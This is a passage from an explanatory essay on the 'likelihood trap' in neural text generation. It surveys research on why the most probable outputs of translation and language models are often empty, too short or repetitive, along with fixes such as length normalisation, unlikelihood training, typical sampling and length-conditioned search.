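Suppose a model gives each token of a good translation a probability of 0.6, and gives the end marker a probability of 1 in 10,000 as the first token. The empty output then has a log-probability of −9.21 for every source sentence, while the log-probability of the good translation falls as the translation gets longer.

| Tokens in the good translation | Its probability | Its log-probability (nats) | Output with the higher score |
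|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 in 1,000 | −5.11 | Good translation |
| 20 | 3.7 in 100,000 | −10.22 | Empty output |
| 40 | 1.3 in a billion | −20.43 | Empty output |

The two are almost equal at 18 tokens. These round numbers are close to measured ones. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) measured an average log-probability of −0.51 nats per token for reference translations in a German–English model, or a probability of 0.60. The model gave the end marker a probability of about 1 in 12,000 as the first token.

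The arithmetic also fits Stahlberg and Byrne's finding that the empty output won for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. For the empty output to lose at 40 tokens, the model would have to give an immediate stop a probability below about one in a billion. Shi and colleagues trained on 4.5 million English–German pairs after removing every pair with an empty side. Seeing no empty translations in 4.5 million examples is good evidence that they are rarer than one in a million, but the count alone is not enough to establish that they are rarer than one in a billion.

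The thesis *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) makes a similar point with a bet. Few people would bet $1,000 to win $1 that a test set has no empty outputs, even with cleaned training data, so their own estimate of the chance of an empty output can't be zero. If the data really has no empty outputs, any probability the model gives them is a model error, but the thesis suggests that "wrong generalisation" may be a better term. A model could also give the empty output zero probability and still rank a one-word translation first.

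### Proposed causes

In *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning*, Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016) attribute length bias to training that handles one token at a time. Their system for suggesting chat replies favoured short ones even after training on billions of examples. They argue that maximum likelihood training separates a right output from a wrong one only at the token where the two diverge.

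In the 20-token example, the good translation and the empty output diverge at the first token, where the right word is 6,000 times as probable as the end marker. This puts the translation's log-probability 8.70 nats above that of the empty output. The other 19 tokens then lower it by 9.71 nats, leaving it 1.01 nats below. Moving the end marker's entire probability to the right word would reduce the training loss by less than 0.0002 nats, so training pushes the model only very weakly in that direction. Regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values, makes extreme probabilities even harder to reach.

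Sountsov and Sarawagi tested this on artificial data in which the most common correct sequence had a probability of 0.54 and a one-token sequence had 0.40. Without regularisation, the model learned the right order. With enough regularisation, it ranked the one-token sequence first, although it still ranked the first tokens correctly. In 27% of the system's wrong predictions on Reddit conversations, the correct reply had the higher probability at the point where the two replies diverged but the lower probability overall. For film and television subtitles, the figure was 21%. They acknowledge that the same training would give correct probabilities with unlimited data and model capacity, so the fault comes from having finite amounts of both.

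Murray and Chiang trace the same difficulty to the requirement that the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to one. If a model gives too much probability to a partial output, later steps can only divide that probability among the continuations, not reduce it. A finished output has only one continuation, the empty one, so it keeps all its probability. The empty output therefore keeps the probability the model gave the end marker at the first step, and the whole correct translation must stay above that to score higher. In one example about British rowers, the empty output scored −10.1, and the correct translation had dropped below that by the third step. The end marker was only the 622nd most probable first token, so a beam of ordinary width would have discarded it at the first step.

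#### Label smoothing

Many developers train translation models with label smoothing, which is meant to prevent overconfidence. The target probability for the right token becomes 0.9 instead of 1, and the rest of the vocabulary shares the remaining 0.1. Shi and colleagues found that this lowered the average log-probability of reference tokens in German–English from −0.40 to −0.51. For a 20-token reference, the total falls from −8.0 to −10.2. The empty output scored −8.94 without smoothing and −9.41 with it, so it scores higher than that reference only when the model is trained with smoothing.

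With a beam of 512 on 200 test sentences, label smoothing raised the share of empty outputs from 43% to 52.5%. Yan, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Digging Errors in NMT*, used exact search on an English–German model and found a larger increase, from 34.9% to 64.7%. Label smoothing therefore makes the problem worse, but it can't be the only cause, since many outputs are empty without it. It is also hard to give up, because *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) found that the best amount for conventionally trained models was always 0.1, which encourages empty outputs. Tuning a model for good results with beam search can thus make its mode worse.

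#### The end marker

Label smoothing does not fully explain why empty translations are so probable. The training data had none, so the end marker should have been about as unlikely to come first as any token in the vocabulary. In the German–English model, it was nearly 4,000 times as probable as the least likely token. Shi and colleagues suggest that this happens because every sentence ends with the same marker. The network represents the marker with a single set of numbers, so training that raises its probability where sentences normally end also raises it a little everywhere else.

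To test this, they gave the model 512 different end markers, one for each possible length. Empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%, though turning label smoothing off for the new markers may have contributed to the drop. The outputs were still only 74% as long as the references, so the model continued to favour translations that were too short.

Variation in the training data mattered too. Between Japanese and Chinese, where sentence length predicts translation length more closely, at most 3% of outputs were empty. Shi and colleagues then removed English–German pairs with unusual lengths. Keeping only the most common 75% of translation lengths for each source length reduced empty outputs from 42.5% to 20%, and keeping only 50% reduced them to 1%. This is a difficulty for the view that the model needs more accurate probabilities. Many of the removed pairs were presumably sound translations,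 so the filtering reduced empty outputs by making the data less like the full range of human translation.

Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, examined whether models' probabilities match how often their predictions are right. In a well-calibrated model, tokens with a probability of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. Their example shows how a small error can make a wider beam harmful. A model gives "That's" a probability of 0.6 and "It's" 0.4, when the right figures are 0.7 and 0.3. If "awesome" follows "That's" with a probability of 0.6 and "ok" follows "It's" with 0.91, a wider beam chooses "It's ok", which has a probability of 0.364 against 0.360 for "That's awesome". Greedy decoding chooses "That's awesome", which is the correct answer and is much more probable than "It's ok" under the right figures.

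Kumar and Sarawagi found that all six translation models they tested were miscalibrated, with the end marker the worst case. In one model, the end marker was correct only 60% of the time when its probability was between 0.90 and 0.95. They then adjusted the probabilities after training, partly by lowering the end marker's probability while much of the source sentence remained untranslated. In five of the six models, this reduced how much BLEU fell with wider beams. For the Transformer, the loss between beam sizes 4 and 12 shrank from 1.2 points to 0.4.

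The recurrent models overestimated the probability of the end marker, which fits the empty outputs, but the Transformer underestimated it, and Stahlberg and Byrne found empty outputs in Transformers too. The likely reason for this mismatch is that the calibration tests group probabilities into bands 0.05 wide, so they provide little evidence about whether a probability of 1 in 10,000 should have been 1 in a billion.

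#### Text the model has not seen

Researchers use the term exposure bias for the mismatch described earlier between training on human text and continuing the model's own text, errors included. Gao suggests that the errors build up quickly, but the essay's evidence is anecdotal and comes from readers who had noticed a sudden drop in the quality of GPT-2's longer texts.

Exposure bias can't explain an empty translation, because the model has not yet written anything when it assigns a probability to the end marker. Kumar and Sarawagi also found poor calibration when the preceding tokens all came from the reference translation. Exposure bias is a more plausible cause of loops, in which the model's own repetitions make up a growing part of the context.

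### Ranking among the top candidates

A model's most probable output gives limited information about the model, because two models may both rank the empty output first while one has excellent translations just below it and the other has nonsense. Yan and colleagues therefore extended exact search to find the ten most probable translations of each sentence. They scored each translation with COMET, an automatic quality measure that follows human ratings more closely than BLEU does, and compared the ranking by quality with the ranking by probability.

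The models' rankings were close to chance. On the measure that Yan and colleagues used, a perfect ordering of ten candidates scores 100% and a random one averages about 80%. Chinese–English models of various sizes scored between 80% and 82%. The models did considerably better than chance at ranking 200 random samples.

The contrast supports the claim that the model's scores are unreliable for its most probable outputs, but part of it may come from the choice of candidates. Random samples probably range from good translations to poor ones, with large differences in log-probability. The ten most probable outputs have much more similar scores, and almost any measure is less informative over a narrow range.

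Yan and colleagues also showed that a model can stop producing empty modes without becoming good at ranking. When they added machine translations of the training sentences to the training data, the share of empty modes fell from 64.7% to 0.9%. The quality scores of the top ten also rose substantially but still left much room for improvement. The researchers suspect the extra data worked by making the model more confident.

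### Correcting for length

The most common fix changes the score rather than the model. Length normalisation divides an output's log-probability by its number of tokens. In the example above, the 20-token translation then scores −0.51. The empty output stays at −9.21 because its only token is the end marker. A word reward instead adds a fixed bonus for every word.

Normalisation and a word reward both recovered most of what wide beams had lost in Murray and Chiang's Russian–English system. With a beam of 1,000, BLEU rose from 3.7 to 25.3 with normalisation and to 25.7 with a word reward, which was better than the uncorrected system at any beam size. Yang and colleagues predicted the right length from the source sentence. With that correction, BLEU rose slightly as the beam widened, from 35.8 at a beam size of about 15 to 36.2 at about 40.

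Stahlberg and Byrne tested normalisation without search errors. A normalised score can rise as an output grows, so they had to keep a separate bound for each length. The search was slow, and these results cover only 48.3% of the test sentences, so the scores differ from those in the earlier table.

| Decoder | BLEU with the plain score | BLEU with length normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, beam size 10 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
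| Beam search, beam size 30 | 36.7 | 36.3 |
| Exact search | 27.2 | 36.4 |

Normalisation restored the length of the outputs, but exact search still scored 0.6 points lower than unnormalised beam search with a beam of 10. Stahlberg and Byrne take this as a sign that normalisation does not fix the underlying problem. A milder reading is that better search no longer did any harm, since exact search did as well as beam search when both used normalised scores (right-hand column). The 0.6-point gap came from the scoring rule, which lowered beam search's score by about as much.

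In another experiment, they forced exact search to return an output of the same length as beam search's, and both scored 37.0 BLEU. When they forced it to match the length of the reference translation instead, it scored 37.9. These results also suggest that, on these sentences and as measured by BLEU, log-probability remained a good guide among translations of a sensible length, and the harm came from using it to compare translations of different lengths.

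Correcting for length has drawbacks. The best word reward varies with the language pair and the beam size, so developers must tune it for each system. In the chat system, Sountsov and Sarawagi found that normalisation produced more long replies but made the short ones less accurate.

### Training against short and repetitive outputs

If training is at fault, changing the training should remove the problem. Kulikov, Eremeev and Cho (2021), in *Characterizing and addressing the issue of oversmoothing in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, tried this for the problem of translations that are too short. They cut off each reference translation at every possible point and checked how often the model scored the cut-off version higher than the complete one. In publicly available and newly trained systems, this happened at 34% to 56% of these points.

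They then continued training with an added penalty whenever stopping early scored higher than finishing the sentence. The rate fell to between 3% and 17%, and the models predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Wide beams did much less damage afterwards, but they still gave worse translations than narrow beams, and translations with narrow beams did not improve. This is good evidence that training can correct much of the bias towards early stops, and that wide beams expose other faults too.

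The best known remedy for repetition is unlikelihood training. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) blame the likelihood objective, because it puts little weight on which token ranks first and trains only next-token prediction. With greedy decoding, 43% of the word sequences in their model's continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Even after human-written passages, the model's top choice had already appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the word the writer used. Exposure bias can't account for that gap. However, even a model that predicted word frequencies perfectly would show some gap, because always taking the top choice favours common words.

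Their method adds a penalty to the usual loss at each step:

loss = −log p(right token) − α × Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum covers every token c that has appeared in the passage, except the correct next token, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α set to 1, the penalty for such a token is 2.30 if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.1. A second version deals with exposure bias by having the model write a continuation and penalising the repeated phrases in it.

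Welleck and colleagues report that the retrained models repeated themselves less while predicting human text about as well as before. In human evaluations, beam search with a retrained model did better than nucleus sampling with an ordinary one. A later method, *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021), added reinforcement learning and reduced both repetition and perplexity. These results show that beam search need not produce loops if the model is trained differently.

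However, the token-by-token version of the penalty can raise the probability of irrelevant tokens, according to *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022). Welleck and colleagues' own analysis shows that when α is 1 and a wrong repeat has a probability above 0.5, the update raises the probability of every other token, whether or not it makes sense.

Gao, who also blames the training objective, doubts this remedy for another reason. It works in practice, but Gao sees no good theoretical reason why less repetition should make a better model of English. Suppose, for example, that writers repeat an earlier word 40% of the time in some context and use a new word 60% of the time. Ordinary training loss is lowest when the model gives the repeat a probability of 0.40. With the unlikelihood penalty at α = 1, the loss is lowest at 0.25. Unlikelihood training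 therefore reduces loops by teaching the model frequencies that differ from those of human writing, and its success doesn't show that the original frequencies were wrong.

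## The view that the most likely output is the wrong target

A model could match the frequencies of human writing exactly and still give its highest probability to a bad output. If so, better training will not get rid of bad modes (most probable outputs), and the mistake is to search for the mode at all. Researchers give three arguments for this view, based on the tiny share of probability that the mode holds, small amounts of noise in the training data, and the amount of information that readers expect from a text.

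### How little probability the mode holds

*Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) argues that researchers had blamed translation models for faults of MAP decoding, which seeks the most probable output. Most of the evidence against the models came from beam search or exact search, so it concerned only one or a few outputs per source sentence. A translation model spreads its probability over an enormous number of outputs. If the most probable one has only a tiny share of it, its properties reveal little about the rest. For example, an empty output can be the most probable one even if the model doesn't underestimate the average length of translations.

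They also point out that MAP decoding treats every translation that doesn't exactly match the reference as equally wrong, as the IBM group assumed when arguing for it.

To study the whole distribution, Eikema and Aziz trained Transformers to translate German, Nepali and Sinhala to and from English. They compared plain samples, beam search outputs and human translations by length, choice of words and word order. The samples mostly resembled the human translations. The beam search outputs differed more from them and were usually shorter.

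They also drew 1,000 samples for each source sentence and added up the probabilities of the distinct translations among them. The table gives the range of averages across translation directions.

| Source sentences | Probability covered by 1,000 samples | Sentences for which the samples included beam search's output |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of the training data, all languages | 16.4–57.8% | 54.3–92.2% |
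| News, English and German | 6.9–9.1% | 44.3–49.3% |
| Separate test sets, Nepali and Sinhala | 0.2–0.9% | 4.8–8.4% |

For 46.7% of the English news sentences, all 1,000 German samples were different, so beam search's output was often a rare event under the model. The empty translation was also rare. Depending on the language and test set, between 2.8% and 33.3% of sentences had any empty samples, and those sentences averaged only about 1.2 empty samples out of 1,000.

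These results weaken the inference from a bad mode to a bad model, but they don't explain why the mode is bad. If a model divided its probability evenly among a million good translations, the mode would be arbitrary but still good. High-probability outputs were also better than average in this study. On English–German news, beam search had a METEOR score of 34.9 and a single sample only 20.5. Choosing the best of 30 samples by comparing them with the reference raised the score to 35.7, so the samples did include good translations. Eikema and Aziz propose looking for them with minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the candidate most similar to the other samples.

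Single samples are often poor translations, which also suggests that the models fit human translation less well than the statistics on length and wording imply. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues compared pairs of French translations of the same English sentence. Two human translations had an average BLEU score of 44.5 against each other, while two samples from the model scored 28.6. The model spread its probability over more varied outputs than translators produce. The flatness that Eikema and Aziz measured is therefore probably due in part to a fault in the model, and not only to the many ways to translate a sentence.

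### A small amount of noise

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, explain how a perfectly trained model can have a mode that is bad as well as improbable. Suppose that there are N good texts, all equally likely, and K bad ones, also equally likely. A fraction e of the data consists of bad texts. Each good text then has a probability of (1 − e)/N and each bad one has a probability of e/K. A bad text is the mode when

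e/K > (1 − e)/N

Multiplying both sides by NK gives eN > K − eK, which rearranges to

e > K/(N + K)

The threshold falls as the number of good texts rises. With ten bad texts, it takes the following values.

| Number of good texts | Noise rate above which a bad text is the mode |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 3 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 101 |
| 1 million | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) | 7.9 × 10^−30 |

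Yoshida and colleagues suppose that a sentence with just a subject, a verb and an object has 20 possible translations, and that a scientific paper has 2^100 possible abstracts. If one abstract in a trillion were one of the ten bad texts, the most likely output of a model with exactly the right probabilities would be bad. This is because there are so few bad texts that each is more probable than any single good one. Sampling from the same model would return a bad abstract only once in a trillion attempts. Yoshida and colleagues call these bad outputs low-entropy distractors.

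This is why Gao's inference from loops being rare to their ranking low can fail. The same reasoning helps explain why the mode is more often empty for longer source sentences, which have far more good translations but still only one empty one. In the Chinese–English model that Yoshida and colleagues examined, the empty output was the mode for 57.7% of sentences. Its probability fell as the source got longer, but much too slowly to offset the growing number of good translations.

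Copied sentences are a real case of such noise. Ott and colleagues found that in 1.1% to 2.0% of the training pairs in two standard translation corpora, the "translation" shared at least half its words with the source. At the earlier example's probability of 0.60 per token, a good translation of ten tokens has a probability of 0.006, so a copy with a probability of 0.01 would be more probable. Ott and colleagues conclude that if no single good translation is as probable as a copy, even a model that matches the data perfectly will have a copy as its mode.

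They tested the effect by adding copies of source sentences, paired with themselves as translations, to a small, clean English–German corpus. When 1% of the translations were copies, BLEU fell by 3.3 points with a beam of 20. When 10% were copies, it fell by more than half at every beam size except 1. The damage depends on beam size because usually only a wide beam keeps a copy past its improbable first word. After three copied words, the model is almost certain to continue copying. In another experiment, they removed suspect sentence pairs from a larger corpus and discarded candidate translations that overlapped too much with the source. Together these steps greatly reduced the harm from wide beams.

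The noise argument proves that a bad mode does not imply a faulty model, but it can't show that noise causes the bad modes researchers have found. Shi and colleagues' model, for example, often gave empty outputs although its training data contained none. Yoshida and colleagues themselves report a similar case, in which they trained a version of GPT-2 on clean data to write the last sentence of very short stories. The empty output was the mode for 28.7% of stories. The model gave it an average probability of 4 or 5 in 10,000, which they attribute to model error. They guess that the extra training had not fully erased what GPT-2 had learned earlier about where a text ends.

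#### When sampling fails and the mode is good

A different kind of noise has the opposite effect. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a set of good 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelt. A perfect model of this data would write stories with ten errors on average. The probability that a sample has none is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. (The paper prints 10^−100, which is the probability that every word is misspelt.) But the mode has no errors, because the correct spelling of each word is more probable than any misspelling.

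Misspellings are high-entropy noise because there are vastly more misspelt stories than clean ones. They ruin sampling but leave the mode, the single most likely output, intact. Top-k sampling, top-p sampling and low temperatures already protect against this noise. Yoshida and colleagues argue that search for the mode has no comparable protection against low-entropy noise, which is concentrated on a few outputs. Length normalisation deals with outputs that are too short, but not with copies of the source text, which are about as long as real translations.

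### Information and the typical set

The third argument draws on information theory, which defines the information content of an output as its negative log-probability. If the logarithm is base 2, the unit is the bit, which is about 0.69 nats. The more predictable a text is, the less information it contains.

In the earlier example of 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence is all heads, with a negative log-probability of 15 bits. A sequence with ten tails has about 47 bits, which equals the entropy of the 100 flips. About 94% of attempts produce a sequence with between 5 and 15 tails, which has 31 to 63 bits.

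The typical set makes this idea precise. For sequences of length T from a source with an entropy of H per symbol, it contains every sequence y for which

|−log p(y)/T − H| < ε

where ε is a small margin. For a source with stable statistics, the typical set holds nearly all the probability once T is large enough. The all-heads sequence has 0.15 bits per flip against an entropy of 0.47, so for any small margin it lies outside the set, despite being the most probable sequence.

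*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) applies this reasoning to text. Its expected information hypothesis is that text people perceive as human-like usually has an information content close to the entropy of natural language. The rationale is that people try to communicate efficiently without confusing one another. Text with much less information than usual is boring, and text with much more is hard to follow. The typical set is an analogy here, because its mathematics does not strictly apply to language models, which stop at an end marker instead of running on indefinitely.

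To test the hypothesis, Meister and colleagues generated stories with GPT-2 and news summaries with BART, another language model, using several decoding methods. Five people rated each text from 0 to 7 on two qualities, such as fluency and naturalness. For each input, they estimated the model's entropy from 100 samples. The information content of human-written texts and the best-rated model outputs clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated outputs tended to have much less information. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy were rated higher on average than texts outside that range (p < 0.001).

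That is good evidence that too little information is bad, though earlier work on the likelihood trap had already shown that ratings fall at the high-probability end. Fewer than 5% of the rated texts had more information than the range allows, so the study barely tests the claim that too much information is also bad.

A harder problem is that plain sampling received the lowest ratings in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of decoding methods, even though plain samples have the right information content almost by definition. The entropy is their average information content, and that average includes the model's mistakes. In the misspelt stories, the 100 words behave like the 100 coin flips, with errors in place of tails. A typical story has ten errors, while the best has none and corresponds to all heads. Typical text resembles what the model has learned, so it is a good target only if most of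 that is good.

### Beam search as a preference for even information

The information argument can also explain why narrow beams work so well in translation. *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) starts from the uniform information density hypothesis in cognitive science, which holds that speakers prefer wordings that spread information evenly. For example, "that" is optional in "How big is the family that you cook for?", but without it, "you" signals both the start of a new clause and its subject, so it carries more information.

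They wrote down a score for which greedy decoding finds the best output exactly. Let uₜ be the information content of the token chosen at step t, and mₜ the information content of the most probable token at that step. The score is

log p(y | x) − λ × Σ (uₜ − mₜ)²

When λ = 0, the best output is the mode. Meister and colleagues proved that as λ grows without limit, the best output becomes the one that greedy decoding returns. They extended the result to beam search by applying a similar penalty to sets of outputs.

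The penalty applies to outputs that have a high total log-probability despite containing one very unlikely token, and the empty translation is the extreme case. In the example from the previous section, the empty output scores −9.21 nats and a good translation of 20 tokens scores −10.22. If every token of the good translation is the most probable one at its step, with a probability of 0.60 (0.51 nats), its penalty is zero and the empty output's penalty is (9.21 − 0.51)², or about 76. The good translation then scores higher for any λ above 0.013.

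The method worked on real translations. On 1,000 English–French test sentences, ordinary beam search scored 36.4 BLEU with a beam of 5 but 14.7 with a beam of 500. With penalties of this kind, a beam of 500 scored between 36.0 and 36.4, compared with 35.1 for length normalisation. Increasing the penalty in exact search also brought BLEU close to the best results from beam search.

However, the researchers also tried penalties that measure unevenness more directly, such as the variance of information content across tokens, and these performed worst. The more successful penalties also discourage improbable tokens, which may be why they help, and evenness may be only a by-product. In open-ended text, evenness is not enough. When GPT-2 gets stuck in a loop, every token is nearly certain, so the text carries almost no information, even though that information is spread very evenly.

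### Sampling typical tokens

In *Locally Typical Sampling*, Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) turned the information argument into a decoding method. They accept that sampling from the typical set of an imperfect model gives poor text, so they require every token to have an information content close to the entropy of the model's probabilities at that step. This is stricter than the hypothesis above, which concerned only the total information content of the whole text.

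At each step, the method calculates the entropy and ranks the tokens by how close their information content is to it, closest first. It keeps tokens in that order until their probabilities add up to at least a chosen value τ, then samples from those. The table shows this for the token after "The dog" in the running example.

| Token | Probability | Information content (nats) | Distance from the entropy of 0.86 |
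|---|---|---|---|
| sleeps | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| naps | 0.05 | 3.00 | 2.14 |

With τ = 0.9, locally typical sampling keeps "sleeps" and "is" and drops "naps", as top-p sampling does. With τ = 0.2, it keeps only "sleeps", while top-p sampling with p = 0.2 would keep only "is", the most probable token. The two methods therefore differ most at low settings, where locally typical sampling can reject a token for being too predictable.

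Meister and colleagues found that in human-written text, the gap between a token's information content and the entropy was usually small and centred on about zero. The narrow spread is more informative than the centring, which only weakly supports the hypothesis because the gap averages zero for any text that follows the model's own probabilities.

Raters gave similar scores to stories that a large GPT-2 generated with different sampling methods. Locally typical sampling averaged 4.15 with τ = 0.2 and 4.13 with τ = 0.95. Top-p sampling scored 4.09 or 4.13, depending on p, and human-written stories scored 4.12, each with a standard error of 0.02. Plain sampling also scored 4.13, although it did badly in other studies, so these raters or questions may not have been sensitive enough to show a difference. On a measure of repetition, where human text scored 0.28, locally typical sampling scored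 0.30 to 0.31, which was better than top-k sampling (0.35) but no better than top-p sampling with p = 0.95.

Under this definition, repetition also counts as typical once a model is in a loop. The model is then almost certain of the next token, so the entropy at that step is close to zero, and so is the information in the token that continues the loop. The method may make loops less likely to start, but it has no way of breaking one.

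### Searching after ruling out bad outputs

The three arguments lead to different advice. Eikema and Aziz would base the choice of output on many samples, and the information argument favours text of ordinary predictability. Yoshida and colleagues would keep searching for the most probable output, but only after ruling out the distractors. If a few bad outputs hide the good ones, the best output should be the mode of what remains. They call this attribute-conditional search, and its target is

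y* = argmax p(y | x, A(y) = a)

Here A is some property of the output, such as its length, and a is the value the decoder asks for.

Fixing the output length tests the claim that high probability is bad in itself. The most probable output of a given length has less information than any other, so it should read badly if the information argument is right. If distractors are the problem, it should read well, because fixing the length rules them out.

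Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find such outputs for lengths of up to 12 tokens. One Chinese headline reported that a bomb in a tourist area of Thailand had killed four people.

| Required length in tokens | Most probable translation | Log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Any | (empty) | −7.91 |
| 4 | Four people died | −9.22 |
| 8 | In Thailand, four people died. | −10.37 |
| 12 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | −9.60 |

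Very short outputs were often incomplete, but those that were long enough were nearly always fluent and relevant to the source. Results for stories were similar. For a story about a girl who gets a telescope, the most probable ending overall was empty, but the most probable ending of seven tokens was "Sarah loved her new telescope.", which was identical to the human writer's ending. In a random sample of 30 such endings, all were grammatical and fitted the story.

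A required length has to suit the content. For one source sentence, the most likely translation of any length was "Now I'm your family." When the researchers required 12 tokens, the model added a hash sign at each end. Stahlberg and Byrne's result from the previous section is consistent with this, since exact search did well once they constrained it to a suitable length.

#### Longer outputs and human raters

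Exact search by length is too slow for ordinary sentences, so Yoshida and colleagues built an approximate version. It is a beam search guided by a classifier, a small model that looks at a partial output and estimates the probability that the finished output will have the desired property. Each partial output receives the score

log p(partial output | x) + log p(a | partial output)

The classifier's estimate appears only once, however long the output is. Under Bayes' rule, each step adds the new estimate and subtracts the previous one, so only the latest estimate and a constant remain.

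In Chinese–English translation, they compared this method with a beam search that could not stop before the required length. With a beam of 5 and the length of the reference as the target, the guided search found the more probable output in 62.5% of cases and the simpler search in 26.4%. The guided translations also scored higher on BLEURT, an automatic metric designed to capture meaning (63.9 against 59.9), while BLEU was almost the same. The simpler search often reached the length limit in the middle of a sentence. In this test, more probable outputs were also better, but the decoder was given the length of the reference, which would not be available in practice.

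The researchers then applied the method to LLaMA-7B, an open model not trained to follow instructions. For some prompts, its single most likely output was empty or repeated the prompt. People compared the answers that guided and ordinary beam search produced for 248 instructions. They preferred the guided answer in 55.0% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 30.5%, and the rest were ties.

This result supports the noise argument less than it seems to. To train the classifier, Yoshida and colleagues labelled outputs with a reward model and counted 82.4% of them as bad. A filter that strict probably removes mediocre answers as well as degenerate ones. The raters' preference may therefore partly reflect the reward model's ability to predict what people like. Yoshida and colleagues themselves call the experiment suggestive.

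The exact searches are cleaner evidence against avoiding high probability as such, but they have two limits. First, twelve tokens leave little room for a loop. Zhang and colleagues' GPT-2 continuations all had 30 tokens, and the most probable of them still copied the opening, so fixing the length is not enough to prevent copying in longer texts. Second, fluent text can be dull. "Sarah was happy with her new telescope." is another of the most probable endings, and it tells the reader almost nothing. The information argument predicts this dullness, but Yoshida and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate how interesting these endings were.

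### Why some tasks have good modes

If bad modes come from having many acceptable outputs, they should disappear in tasks with only a few. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) compares translation with grammar correction, in which a model rewrites a sentence without its errors. "Hello wrold." has one obvious correction, while even a one-word greeting has several translations. In the noise formula, when a task has one good output and one bad one, the good output remains the most likely until more than half of the data is noise.

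Stahlberg and colleagues measured how open a task is by how much people's answers differ. They took several human answers for each input, counted the edits needed to turn one into another, and divided the average number of edits by the average answer length. For example, "The dog is sleeping." and "The dog sleeps." are two edits apart and have an average length of 4.5, counting words and full stops, so they score 0.44. Translation scored considerably higher than grammar correction, and longer sentences scored higher in both tasks.

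They used the same Transformer design for both tasks and trained without label smoothing. The results were very different.

| | Translation | Grammar correction |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of wider beams on quality | Falls sharply after a beam size of 4 | Levels off after a beam size of 10 |
| Sentences where beam search misses the mode | More than 20%, even with a beam of 500 | None with beams wider than 10 |
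| Sentences where exact search finishes within 1,000 steps | About 50% | Nearly 100% |

In grammar correction, the most probable output held 40% of the probability on average, and these outputs were not too short. In translation, even 1,000 candidates together covered half the probability for only a tiny fraction of sentences. Within each task, too, the more the human answers to a sentence differed, the less probability its 100 most probable candidates held, with a rank correlation of −0.53 for English–German translation.

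The comparison is confounded because the two tasks differ in more than the number of good outputs. Copying the input is a serious failure in translation, but in grammar correction the copy is often nearly right. A model that copies too often would therefore do much less damage in grammar correction.

#### Changing only how open the task is

Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, varied one task gradually. They trained translation models on transcribed talks, cutting the source sentences to a set percentage of their length but leaving the translations whole. The percentage ranged from 100%, which is ordinary translation, down to 0%, where the model has to write a sentence without any source text. The network, the amount of data and the kind of output stayed the same.

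There was almost no degenerate repetition when the models were given the full source, and repetition increased steadily as they were given less of it. For one German sentence about a newspaper columnist, the model given the full source produced a sensible translation, while the model given 20% of it used "the first person in the world" three times in one sentence.

Length bias also got worse as the task became more open-ended, which surprised the researchers because earlier work had treated it mainly as a translation problem. Greedy decoding produced text that was too long and repetitive, while wider beams produced text that was too short. Random samples from the same models had nearly the right length and no unusual repetition, regardless of how much of the source the models saw. This supports Eikema and Aziz's claim that the most probable outputs have these faults but the distribution as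 a whole does not.

More open tasks are therefore more likely to have bad modes, even with the same model and kind of data. The reason is less clear. Entropy rises as the source gets shorter and could be the cause, but when Riley and Chiang raised it with label smoothing instead, length and repetition in beam search barely changed. This seems to conflict with the studies in the previous section, where label smoothing produced more empty outputs. However, those studies used exact search or a beam of 512, while Riley and Chiang's widest beam was 20, which usually misses the empty output.

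Riley and Chiang tentatively suggest that the problem lies in neural models, which may still be too insensitive to context, and that a full source sentence largely makes up for this. A model that ignored context and used only the frequency of each word would give an empty output as its most probable one, because every sentence has an end marker and each further word lowers the probability. Greedy decoding would repeat "the" forever, since "the" is more common than the end marker, and random samples would be nonsense. Riley and Chiang saw milder versions of all three failures in models that were given little of the source sentence.

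## The view that log-probability is a proxy which strong selection breaks

The views described so far attribute the problem to either the trained model or the decision to search for its most probable output. A third view attributes it to selection itself. Among ordinary outputs, those with higher log-probability tend to be somewhat better, so a decoder that favours them produces better text. Choosing the maximum, however, selects outputs that rarely appear in samples, and nobody had checked that the relationship holds for them. On this view, the likelihood trap is a case of Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern phrased as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

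Applying Goodhart's law to log-probability is largely an inference from research done for other purposes. Zhang and colleagues call log-probability a good proxy for quality and warn against maximising it, but they do not mention Goodhart's law or examine what causes the likelihood trap. The works below that analyse the law discuss metrics in general or reward models. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) comes closest to applying it to log-probability, in a remark that describes the maximum a posteriori as a proxy for a whole distribution and suggests that an attacker could exploit it by planting training data.

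### Four kinds of failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

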